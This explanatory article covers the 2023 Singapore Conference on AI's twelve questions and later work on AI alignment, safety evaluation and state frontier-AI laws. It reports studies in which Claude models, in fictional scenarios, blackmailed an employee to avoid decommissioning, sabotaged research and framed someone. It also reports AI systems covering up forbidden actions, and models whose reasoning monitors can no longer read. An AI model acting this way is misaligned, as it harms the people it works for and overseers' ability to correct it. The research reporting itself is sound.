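# The 2023 Singapore Conference on AI and its twelve questions

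## How the conference chose and wrote its questions

Forty-two invited experts wrote twelve questions about artificial intelligence at the Singapore Conference on AI for the Global Good (SCAI), held from 4 to 6 December 2023. They chose questions whose answers they believed would allow people to develop and use AI for the benefit of the whole world. They published each question with a short text explaining their assumptions, the smaller questions it involved, and how people might later recognise progress. The questions and texts are together called the SCAI Questions.

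The meeting took place a year after the release of ChatGPT, when governments were setting up a series of AI forums. Britain had hosted its AI Safety Summit a month earlier, the G7 countries had begun their Hiroshima Process, and the United Nations had just convened an advisory body on AI. Singapore's organisers wanted their guests to agree on the questions before debating what to do. The second Singapore Conference on AI, in 2025, had a narrower subject, research priorities for reliable, secure and safe AI, and published the result as the Singapore Consensus.

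### Organisers, delegates and purpose

Singapore's Ministry of Communications and Information and its Smart Nation Group ran the conference with the Topos Institute, an independent research organisation whose usual work includes open-source software for scientific modelling. The ministry was renamed the Ministry of Digital Development and Information in July 2024, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *SCAI 2023*. The Smart Nation Group is the part of the Prime Minister's Office that drives the digitalisation of public services. The conference's directors included Brendan Fong, the chief executive of Topos; He Ruimin, Singapore's chief AI officer; and Weng Wanyi, who headed the country's National AI Office.

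The Singapore Conference on AI's *Our brain trust of AI Experts* lists the names and posts of all 42 delegates. Fifteen were primarily university professors, most of them in computer science, though they included a philosopher (Seth Lazar), a social scientist (Alondra Nelson) and a specialist in medicine (Wong Tien Yin). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the model-sharing company Hugging Face each had at least one delegate, and many start-up founders and a few investors also attended. Delegates from nonprofits included Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology, and Iqbal Dhaliwal of J-PAL, a centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that tests anti-poverty programmes.

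The mix of countries was unusual for the time. Delegates from Peking, Tsinghua and Fudan universities and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence attended alongside staff of the leading American laboratories, and others came from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. No delegate had a listed post at an African or Latin American institution. Only one, Marwan Alserkal of the Emirati government's AI office, had a listed post in a government department, although the organisers described the group as drawn from academia, industry and government. Ilyas Khan, a delegate and the founder of the quantum computing company Quantinuum, also chaired Topos.

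On the first day, Josephine Teo, the Minister for Communications and Information, conceded that AI conferences were "a dime a dozen" and explained the purpose of this one (Teo, 2023, *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the Singapore Conference*). Existing international efforts dealt with governance, with preventing risks, or with applying AI to problems such as climate change. SCAI was to step back and ask what stood in the way of good development and use of AI. Teo wanted "sharp and specific" questions, and compared them to acupuncture needles placed at a few points to affect a whole system. The questions were also meant to go further than existing declarations of principle by stating the outcome wanted, the current state of the art, promising approaches and a way to measure progress. Teo called SCAI "an experiment" and did not claim to know whether three days would be enough.

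At the conference's opening dinner on 4 December, Lawrence Wong, then deputy prime minister, launched Singapore's second National AI Strategy, a plan for the next three to five years. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2 to uplift Singapore's social and economic potential* (2023) set out its two goals: "excellence", meaning that the country would try to lead in a few selected areas, and "empowerment", meaning that ordinary people and firms should be able to use AI with confidence. In *Launch of Singapore's Second National AI Strategy*, Wong (2023) hoped that the delegates' conversations would become a rallying point for international debate and action. He also took a firm position on a matter they were about to discuss, arguing that licensing AI systems only on proof that they would cause no harm would very likely stifle innovation.

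### From 170 candidates to twelve

Apart from the ministers' speeches, the programme consisted entirely of discussion, with no keynote lectures, parallel tracks or panels. According to *SCAI* (2024), an account by the co-organiser Topos Institute, the reason was that experts tend to arrive at such meetings with their positions already formed. They disagree about whether AI is mainly an opportunity or a danger, and about whether to worry about present social harms or existential ones. They therefore easily start presenting solutions before they have agreed on a goal. The organisers hoped that framing questions together would break this habit.

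Vaughn Tan, a management scholar at University College London who helped to design the programme, described the method in *The hot-air balloon conference*. The title contrasts a normal conference, which runs like a train to a known station, with one that drifts but can still be steered. The work went through five phases:

1. The organisers and delegates mapped the whole field broadly, so that the questions to come would cover as much of it as possible.
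2. Delegates proposed candidate questions, about 170 in all by Topos's count.
3. They grouped similar candidates into clusters.
4. They voted on the clusters. Topos calls the votes "indicative", which normally means that a vote shows where support lies without binding anyone.
5. Small groups then refined the wording of the questions that remained and wrote the accompanying texts.

Because the delegates clustered the proposals before voting, the final twelve questions are probably headings that each combine several proposals, rather than twelve individual proposals that beat 158 others. This would help to explain why some of them are so broad. Neither Topos nor Tan gives the vote counts or lists the original candidates, so an outsider cannot tell which topics were narrowly rejected.

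Nobody could plan a day's programme until the previous day's results were in. Tan describes how, in the early hours of 5 December, three of the five members of the programming team were still working out the room layout and timetable for a session due to start at nine. Nearly 30 facilitators and note-takers, from the civil service and private companies, were briefed at most an hour before each day began, and perhaps 80 more people handled logistics. Tan saw this strain as part of the design, arguing that a meeting that leaves room for unexpected success must also leave room for outright failure. The delegates finished a 74-page report from scratch within the three days and announced the questions at a press conference on the last day.

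### "Foundational" and "tractable"

The conference looked for questions that were both foundational and tractable. Topos Institute calls a question foundational if a good answer would unlock answers to other important questions about AI. Tan pictures a stack of stones with the foundational question at the bottom. A question is tractable if people can make progress on it and can tell when they have.

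The two standards are in tension. Almost every other question depends on "How can AI be good for everyone?", but nobody would know where to start on it. A question about the scoring of one particular test could be settled in a month, but the answer would lead to very little else. The organisers therefore asked delegates, in the refining phase, to adjust the wording until the two standards were in balance. The balance differs between questions. The governance question, on the "optimal" structures and regulation for AI, is well towards the foundational end. The disinformation question is much closer to the tractable end, since it is about which "speed bumps" and incentives would suit the channels that carry content.

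The three-part form of the texts follows from the same two standards. The first part, "context and assumptions", states what the authors believed about the situation, on the theory that people who disagree should at least state their premises. The second part states the question exactly and breaks it into smaller ones. The authors could also use it to show what depended on the answer. The third, "indicators of progress", supports the claim of tractability by describing what a successful response might look like, and usually lists obstacles.

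The delegates' *SCAI Question 9*, on catastrophic risks and present harms, is a good example. It assumes, among other things, that there may be warning signs before a catastrophe and that AI could cause one without reaching human-level ability in every area. The question then divides into several: what the warning signs are for each risk, who should watch for them, who decides whether a risk is worth taking, and how to recover if prevention fails. It counts thresholds fixed in advance as one form of progress, for instance for computing power or for demonstrations of dangerous abilities.

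They do not say where those thresholds should lie, which is typical of the twelve texts in the SCAI Questions. Each is a structured discussion of possible approaches and known difficulties, and none offers a settled answer. The wording of Question 9 even acknowledges the delegates' "diverse opinions" on how severe and how likely the risks are.

The third part is the most uneven. In *SCAI Question 7*, on access and competition, it ends with outcomes an observer could look for, such as a market with both small and large independent AI providers. In *SCAI Question 10*, on disinformation, it mostly lists measures to adopt, such as a digital identity system, without explaining what would count as success. None of the texts gives a target figure or deadline for any indicator. Someone checking the indicators years later can often tell whether something of the kind has appeared, but much less often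 whether there is enough of it.

### The twelve questions

The full wording is in the government's press release of 6 December 2023, Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Global Experts Identify Critical Questions of AI Development & Deployment at SCAI* (2023). In paraphrase, and with the numbers of the Singapore Conference on AI's *List of SCAI Questions*, they are:

1. How can developers make AI systems that work reliably and deserve their users' trust?
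2. How can countries collect high-quality data for AI and share it, both at home and across borders?
3. Which institutions and rules are best suited to governing AI?
4. How should AI advance so that it helps to solve scientific problems that matter to all of humanity?
5. What can brains, and the way minds develop, teach the designers of new kinds of AI?
6. How can societies find out which values and norms AI systems ought to follow, and how can developers build them in?
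7. At which points in the AI industry do access, control and competition need protecting, and by what means?
8. How can AI make education more effective, more efficient and easier to reach around the world?
9. How can people reduce both the catastrophic risks and the present harms of AI while they disagree about how serious, likely, near and reversible these are?
10. What obstacles and incentives would lead content channels to limit the damage from campaigns of false or misleading information?
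11. How can organisations working for social good judge whether an AI model will help them, and put it to use well?
12. How can the world establish sound methods for testing the safety of AI, and keep them up?

Questions 1, 6, 9 and 12 are mainly about making AI systems safe and getting them to behave as intended. Questions 2, 3 and 7 deal with the governance of AI and access to the data and other resources that go into it. Questions 4, 8 and 11 are about using AI in science, in education and for social good. Question 5 is about new designs for AI, and question 10 is about the spread of false information.

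### Standing and early use

The way the delegates were chosen and worked limits what readers can conclude from the list. The organisers chose the group, and a different 42 people might well have produced a different twelve questions. Three days left no time for outside review. The texts carry no authors' names, so a reader who doubts an assumption cannot find out who proposed it or whether anyone at the table objected. The delegates did argue, and Topos recalls one table still debating AI and safety hours after the day's writing had ended. The questions are also unranked, which is a real loss for a funder or a ministry that can afford to work on only two or three of them. The lack of a ranking is slightly odd, given that the delegates had selected for questions whose answers would help answer others.

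In the foreword to the Singapore Conference on AI's *The SCAI Questions* (2023), the organisers called the questions a best effort and "certainly not final", and invited others to build on them. They added that the texts do not necessarily represent the views of any individual participant or of the organisers, and that the numbering is only for ease of reference. The report's official title begins with "Preliminary Conversations". The foreword describes the results of three days of work more accurately than the government's press release of the same week, which presented the twelve questions as a comprehensive set of challenges that could steer research goals and policy worldwide.

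Four members of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a panel of experts advising the Secretary-General, attended SCAI. According to the Topos Institute, they used the report to inform discussions at the body's meeting in New York later that week.

Teo named the four in the opening speech: the delegates Jaan Tallinn, Marietje Schaake and Alondra Nelson, and the conference director He Ruimin. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists all four. A timeline in the advisory body's draft slides, *Governing AI for Humanity*, puts the New York meeting on 7 and 8 December, directly after SCAI closed.

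The four members had the conference's report and the opportunity to use it, but the only evidence that they did is the account of one of the organisers. Topos does not say which questions came up in New York or what became of them, and it cites no UN document. Teo gave her speech before the questions existed, so it is not evidence of their use. On 21 December the UN AI Advisory Body (2023) launched an interim report with proposals on scanning for risks and on international collaboration over data, computing capacity and talent. Some of these proposals overlap with the SCAI Questions, but the themes were common in 2023, so the overlap does not indicate borrowing.

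## The questions about safe and aligned systems

Four of the twelve questions concern how AI systems behave: whether they work dependably (Question 1), which values they follow (Question 6), how people can prevent the harm they might cause (Question 9) and how to test them (Question 12). In December 2023, when the delegates wrote these texts, most people knew AI as a chatbot. Since then the leading models have become agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. This change has tested several of the delegates' premises in practice.

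### Reliability and trustworthiness

SCAI's *Reliability & Trustworthiness*, the text of Question 1, distinguishes between "reliable" and "trustworthy", which people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A reliable system consistently meets a well-defined set of requirements, even in new or changing conditions. A self-driving car is reliable if it keeps to a stated standard of speed and stability in all kinds of weather and traffic. A medical language model is reliable if the information it gives is accurate and up to date. This requirement is hard to meet because medical knowledge keeps changing after the model's training ends.

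Trustworthiness is a relation between a system and its users. It depends on whether the system behaves as they expect, respects norms of fairness, and holds up when someone tries to subvert it. A self-driving car could meet every technical requirement and still seem untrustworthy to people because it drives unlike a human. A language model could lose users' trust by being biased against certain groups. The delegates considered reliability necessary but not sufficient for trustworthiness, because users also need to be able to follow how the system reaches its decisions, and the requirements have to suit the users' situation.

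The car example is weaker than it looks, because a car that brakes earlier than any human driver may unsettle its passengers but be safer as a result. A developer can also increase people's trust in a system without making it more trustworthy, for instance by giving a chatbot a confident tone. The delegates' wish for systems that recognise and communicate the limits of their own knowledge is a better guide, since it would bring people's trust closer to what the system deserves.

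Most of the practical difficulty is in writing down the requirements. An engineer can specify a car's stability in numbers, but there are countless acceptable ways to summarise a patient's history, which makes the summaries hard to score automatically. The delegates wanted tests that were cheap and reproducible yet close to real use, including trials with actual users. They left open whether anyone could go beyond testing and prove that a model meets its specification.

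The signs of progress they named included better benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), a steady supply of new ones in case developers tune their models to the old, and a set of engineering principles for reliability like those that manufacturers use. They also counted the use of AI in more fields, with more autonomy and for longer periods. That last sign is weak because companies deploy AI to save money or keep up with competitors, so the rapid spread of agents is better evidence that they are useful than that they are reliable.

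### Whose values, and how to build them in

A system that reliably does what its user wants can still do great harm if the user is malicious. Aligning AI with "human values" is no safer, because some human values are abhorrent. In SCAI's *Values & Norms To Align AI*, the text of Question 6, the delegates therefore treated the choice of values as an ordinary political problem of collective decision. According to MINT Research's *Singapore Conference on AI*, Seth Lazar, the philosopher in the group, helped write the text.

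The delegates divided the norms into three layers, each with its own decision-makers:

- **Global:** The whole world agrees on a minimum, much as it has agreed on basic human rights. This would cover which highly capable systems nobody should be able to produce, and the least that people may expect of any AI system's behaviour.
- **National or regional:** States, or bodies such as the European Union, add more substantive rules. They may differ here, as they already do over civil and political rights.
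- **Company or individual:** Companies, other groups and individuals choose the rest within those limits. The delegates compared this layer to personal virtue: someone who merely obeys the law is not yet honest or loyal.

*Claude's Constitution*, from the AI developer Anthropic, is an example of norms that a company has chosen. It describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models and is used in training them, though Anthropic concedes that Claude may not always behave as described. The document goes well beyond the minimum, as the delegates hoped developers would. It also shows a gap in their scheme, which sorts norms by who decides them and gives little weight to how many people they affect. A company's choices about a widely used model can affect more people than the laws of most countries.

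Some of the norms have no familiar precedent. The delegates asked whether an AI agent acting on a person's behalf has the same duties as a human agent, what rules should apply when AI agents deal with each other, and whether societies should pursue AI beyond a certain level of capability. They thought AI might help people deliberate about these questions, but warned against letting technology replace politics.

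The other half of Question 6 is how to build the chosen norms into a system. Developers first train a language model to predict enormous amounts of text (pretraining), then adjust its behaviour with a much smaller round of training (fine-tuning). One common fine-tuning method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's responses and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely.

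The delegates doubted that this would be enough. They expected any thin layer of fine-tuning to fail under deliberate attack. They also thought that human feedback suited chatbots better than agents. People who rate a chatbot's answers are rating what the developer wants to improve, but an agent has to be judged by what it does in the world, and ratings of text may not carry over to that. The delegates suggested also looking at how training data is selected, how models could be made to unlearn things, and how values could be put into pretraining itself.

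Anthropic's Claude 4 models provided a good test of the doubt about agents. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why these models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model was working through a company's email and could stop its own decommissioning by blackmailing an employee about an affair. Nearly all of the models' training in harmless behaviour was chat without tools. This training had worked well enough for chatbots but failed for agents, as the delegates had predicted.

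The researchers considered whether part of the training had accidentally rewarded the bad behaviour, and concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training. In unfamiliar situations, the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining, which includes a lot of science fiction about rogue machines. The model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

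They then tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour across three dilemmas: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.

| Additional training examples | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI declines to misbehave in scenarios much like the test | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
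| Similar scenarios, but the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last row is surprising because plain chat conversations, in which the user had the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, improved the model's conduct as an agent with about one twenty-eighth of the text. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, the rate went back up to 19%.

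So the delegates were right about the human feedback training of their day, but too pessimistic about fine-tuning in general. A small amount of it had a large effect once the examples included good reasons as well as good behaviour. Later work also supported their suggestion about pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs, written to resemble pretraining text, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In separate experiments, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which documents about their intended values they had been trained on beforehand. Earlier training evidently helps to determine how a model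 extends fine-tuning examples to new cases.

These results do not address the delegates' other worry, deliberate attacks, because nobody in the dilemmas was trying to break the model's safeguards. It is also unclear how far the improvement extends, because training directly on scenarios like the test reduced misbehaviour in the test but not in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but still misbehaved in very different situations more often than its successor Opus 4.5. The delegates described this danger of tuning to the benchmark under Question 1. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim to have solved alignment, and say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat where its training rewards cheating.

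Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), at the same company, gave a gloomier assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic had been using the improved training in every production model since Opus 4.5. The two accounts are compatible, because a method can nearly eliminate bad behaviour on a fixed set of tests and still leave plenty of it elsewhere.

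Lindsey also reported that checking on models is becoming harder. Developers often look for problems by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI reported a similar problem with its GPT-6 Astra. Under Question 6, the delegates named "deceptive alignment" as an obstacle, meaning that a model appears to accept the intended values in training but departs from them in use. This is harder to rule out when people can read less of a model's reasoning. Lindsey's team is responding with methods that inspect the model's internal activity directly.

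### Warning signs and biological weapons

If alignment can fail, people need to notice serious danger early. SCAI's *Mitigating Catastrophic Risks & Ongoing Harms*, the delegates' text on Question 9, covers harm from accidents, malice and indifference, as well as harm for which no single party is responsible, such as widespread addiction to a technology. The delegates wanted people to define warning signs and responses beforehand, so that gradually increasing danger would not go unnoticed. The possible signs they listed included computing power, dangerous abilities, job losses, lawsuits and impersonations.

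The delegates asked sub-questions about warning signs, monitoring, decisions and recovery, and also asked how soon each danger might arrive. The possibility that AI could help someone make a biological weapon is a useful case to work through, because developers and researchers have studied it unusually closely.

Leading AI models already outperform experts on biology benchmark questions about laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. Such scores seem an obvious warning sign, but they cannot show whether a model could give a beginner useful help over weeks of practical work, because making a virus or a toxin takes manual skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Access to AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether the novices completed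 a core set of tasks.

That is reassuring about those models and users. The researchers fixed their analysis plan before they knew which participants had used AI, which makes the result more credible. But a trial of this size can still miss a modest benefit, and the models it tested were well over a year old by the end of 2026. Slow, careful trials are limited as warning systems because people are using stronger models by the time the results appear.

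Anthropic uses two thresholds of its own. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic treats its recent models as having reached CB-1. It judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In September 2026, it held the same view of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

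In November it decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the line either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the model's safety documentation, quotes the results of a trial in which experts used the model on demanding scientific problems, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another involving rare-earth elements. Thirteen of the 16 participants on the bacteriophage problem and 14 of the 16 on the rare-earth problem said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work unaided would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the slightly earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was often wrong about which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

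Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision but was "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance", meaning the day when someone finds a way around the models' remaining weaknesses and their usefulness jumps. Mowshowitz also could not tell what higher number would have triggered the threshold. This is a serious objection to how the delegates' idea has worked in practice. Anthropic's thresholds are fixed in advance, as the delegates wanted, but their wording leaves the decision to judgement. If each model is only somewhat better than the last, nobody is forced to say at any particular release that the threshold has been crossed.

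The delegates' premise that warning signs may exist is partly right. Signs exist, and for this risk they point to growing danger, but nobody has shown that they would provide advance warning of a sudden jump. Assessments are now only months apart, which leaves little time to prepare a response after a bad result.

Anthropic does most of the monitoring itself and sets the threshold it monitors for. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists a change to the threshold for novel weapons. An outside analysis, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, urges the company to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run more trials with human participants and commission independent risk assessments. The delegates had likewise asked for auditors without conflicts of interest.

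Anthropic also decides how much risk to accept in return for useful science. Mythos 5.2 is available only to organisations it has vetted. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the public gets the same underlying model under the name Fable 5.2, with strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. These safeguards also stop legitimate work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the biology blocks on the earlier Fable 5 by about 85% because they were catching too many harmless requests. It continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons. The delegates' remaining sub-question, how to recover after a failure, is largely outside a developer's control because recovery depends on disease surveillance,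 vaccines and hospitals.

### Testing for safety

Anthropic's biology trials are examples of safety evaluation, the subject of Question 12. In SCAI's *Methodologies For AI Safety Evaluation*, the delegates defined safety broadly, to mean that a system works as expected and avoids unacceptable harm, including psychological harm and damage to the economy or to democracy. They judged purely technical tests inadequate because many harms, such as a gradual increase in loneliness or loss of autonomy, arise only after people have used a product for some time.

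They proposed measuring conditions before and after a system's release to see whether harm had increased. For a companion chatbot, researchers would need to know how lonely its likely users were beforehand, how many people started using it and how the company later modified it. Even then, loneliness might have risen for other reasons, so a convincing study would also need comparable people who did not use the chatbot. Baselines and comparison groups both become harder to obtain as AI spreads. More than a billion people now use it, and it is probably too late to measure a clean baseline for many effects.

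The delegates also divided responsibility between developers, who make AI components, and deployers, who build them into products for the public. A deployer should choose components that have passed adequate tests, and should have a clear way to report users' problems to the developer, who should then redesign the system. If a clinic's appointment assistant, built on another company's model, started giving dangerous medical advice, the assistant's supplier would be responsible for having chosen the model, and the model's developer would be responsible for fixing it. The delegates left open who decides what counts as adequate testing in each sector.

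They suggested collecting such reports through an AI version of the computer emergency response teams that handle security flaws in software. It would gather and analyse failures from many sources and work with companies to correct them. Some new laws require developers to report serious incidents. The analogy with software is helpful but imperfect, because a software company can often fix a flaw by changing a few lines of code, whereas an AI developer may have to retrain a model. The Claude experiments show how easily retraining can remove a symptom without fixing the underlying problem.

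Question 12 rests on the premise that sound methods can become common standards. Government-backed AI safety institutes have tested this in a series of joint exercises. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led one on whether models' safeguards work in different languages, according to Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on "Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages"*. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. The participants had both people and AI models judge the responses and compared the results, because human judges are too slow and expensive for large-scale testing.

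The AI judges need testing too. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) recommends checking how their verdicts vary with the judging model and with the wording and language of its instructions. If such details can change a verdict, two institutes could test the same model for the same fault and report different scores.

The next exercise tested agents for risks involving leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes how the participants adapted existing English tests and translated them into eight other languages, with native speakers checking the translations. Singapore ran the tests with its Moonshot toolkit and gave everyone a guide to judging the results. Drawing on the earlier exercise, the group used two AI judges instead of one, asked the human judges for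 more detailed observations, and translated the instructions as well as the tasks to see what effect this had.

These exercises partly support the premise. Institutes from very different countries agreed on a shared procedure and improved it from one round to the next. But much of the uniformity in the exercise on agents came from Singapore running the main tests centrally, while France and South Korea added variations. With a mature standard, separate laboratories could run a test independently and get the same result. The language exercise also lacked the United States and China, whose companies build most of the strongest models.

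The institutes have also concentrated on how models behave in tests, which is the easier part of what the delegates wanted. A challenge that Singapore's media regulator and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence held in late 2024 came closer to ordinary life, but it too concentrated on the models' behavior in tests. Singapore AISI reports that more than 350 people from nine countries probed four language models for stereotypes, in English and in regional languages. They could find out which prejudices the models reproduced, but not whether using the models made people more prejudiced.

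## The questions about governing, sharing and using AI

The other eight questions are more about institutions than about how AI systems behave. Two of them raise the broadest political issues: how governments should regulate AI (Question 3), and what to do when a few companies control most of the computing power and data (Question 7). When the delegates met, no American state had a safety law for the most advanced models. Three states have since passed one, so the delegates' way of describing regulation can now be applied to real statutes.

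### Six choices in regulating AI

SCAI's *Governance Structure & Regulatory Measures*, the delegates' text of Question 3, divides the design of regulation into six choices. The table applies them to New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The details come from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that gave the Act its final form.

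| Choice | What the delegates asked | New York's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Who is entitled to set the rules? | An elected legislature and governor |
| Sector scope | Should rules cover all AI, one sector or one use? | General-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, whatever their use |
| Type of tool | Laws, standards, voluntary codes or something else? | A law that makes developers write, publish and follow their own safety framework |
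| Point of intervention | At which stage, and before or after the fact? | Registration and publication beforehand, incident reports afterwards |
| Level of government | City, country, region or world? | One state, with room for an equivalent federal reporting rule |
| Accountability | Who enforces the rules, and how? | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |

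The Act places the heaviest duties on companies that have trained such a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Their frameworks must explain how they define dangerous capabilities, protect unreleased models from theft and manage the risks of using models internally. The Act covers only catastrophes, meaning single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or escaped control. The Act does not cover gradual harms such as loneliness.

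New York takes a hybrid approach. A company must have a framework and can be fined for breaking it, but the company decides what it contains, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to promise little. As Anthropic's biology thresholds illustrate, officials can check whether a company ran the tests it promised more easily than whether it judged the results correctly. The Act also doesn't let officials block a model because they think it is dangerous. A large developer must register by filing a statement of its ownership and contacts before operating in the state, but it doesn't need a licence.

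Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. An AI agent that broke into a company's computers without hurting anybody would probably not count, unless it caused damage on a catastrophic scale or deceived its own developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Under Question 12, the delegates proposed collecting a much broader range of failures.

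The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the top category. Smaller developers of frontier models must also report incidents, but the Act's main fines apply only to large ones. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act, and incident reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law. From 2028, the state office that receives the reports will send the governor and legislative leaders an anonymised summary each year. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced an enforcement team on 17 November and that registration has opened, but there is no enforcement record to judge yet.

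California's law, SB 53, came first and has been in force since January 2026. It has the same revenue threshold as New York's. One marked difference, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), is that California allows 15 days for incident reports. Illinois followed in July 2026 and went further on accountability. From 2028, it will require large developers to have an annual audit by an independent third party, with rules on the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Neither California nor New York requires such audits.

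Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, thinks the three laws together amount to a national standard in practice, because the companies they cover operate across the country. That helps meet the delegates' wish for coherent regulation but complicates legitimacy, since people in the other 47 states had no vote on the rules. Coordination between the states is still loose. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that they exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already have. The RAISE Act allows New York's new AI office to pass reports to other government bodies, so the main obstacle in New York may be practical rather than legal.

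### Innovation and the "optimal" structure

The delegates assumed that effective, efficient and legitimate regulation is "a precondition for trusted and sustainable advancement of AI" rather than an obstacle to innovation. Many politicians disagree, at least about strict rules. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required shutdown mechanisms and extensive testing, and imposed strict liability (an obligation to pay for harm even without negligence). The governor vetoed it over fears for California's competitiveness in AI, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Lawrence Wong had made a similar argument against licensing at the conference's opening dinner.

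A more specific objection comes from John Bailey, who argues in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up, so regulation should start with compulsory transparency. The delegates also listed "regulatory lags" among the obstacles, so the disagreement is more about how much detail to put into law than about whether to regulate.

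The delegates' premise is hard to refute as worded, because anyone can exclude a rule that stifles innovation by calling it "inefficient". As a claim about technical progress, it is false, since AI advanced very quickly before any state had a frontier safety law. It is more plausible as a claim about trust, which companies cannot easily earn by vouching for themselves. Developers kept releasing stronger models in 2026 with SB 53 in force, so a transparency law evidently need not stop them, though this is weak evidence of what SB 1047 would have done.

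The word "optimal" in Question 3 is also a problem, because people can only identify the best structure if they agree on what it should achieve. The delegates conceded that some differences between countries are unavoidable because their ideologies and values differ. A government that cares most about free expression and one that cares most about social stability can reasonably choose different rules based on the same evidence, so no research could find an optimum for both.

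Evidence is more useful for comparing rules with the same purpose. The three states define catastrophic risk in almost the same way, so officials could compare what a company tells New York after three days with what it tells California after 15, and see whether the early report has too little detail to be useful. The Illinois audits will be harder to evaluate because the same few companies operate in all three states, which leaves no similar group of unaudited developers for comparison.

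Differences in values matter most at the international level. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, to be agreed during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
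- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The two aims about disclosure and independent checks resemble the American state laws, which suggests that some agreement on method is possible. The other aims depend more on values. Burnham said that "elected governments" must shape the future of AI, but the G20 includes China and Saudi Arabia, and its members will not all define "bad actor" the same way. A short list of common minimums, like the global layer of norms in Question 6, is therefore more realistic than a single system of regulation.

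Of the delegates' six choices, Burnham has settled which level of government should act and said almost nothing about enforcement. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, puts the Manchester summit in November 2027. The Compact is an example of the new international cooperation that the delegates counted as progress, but it is only a proposal so far.

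### Concentrated power

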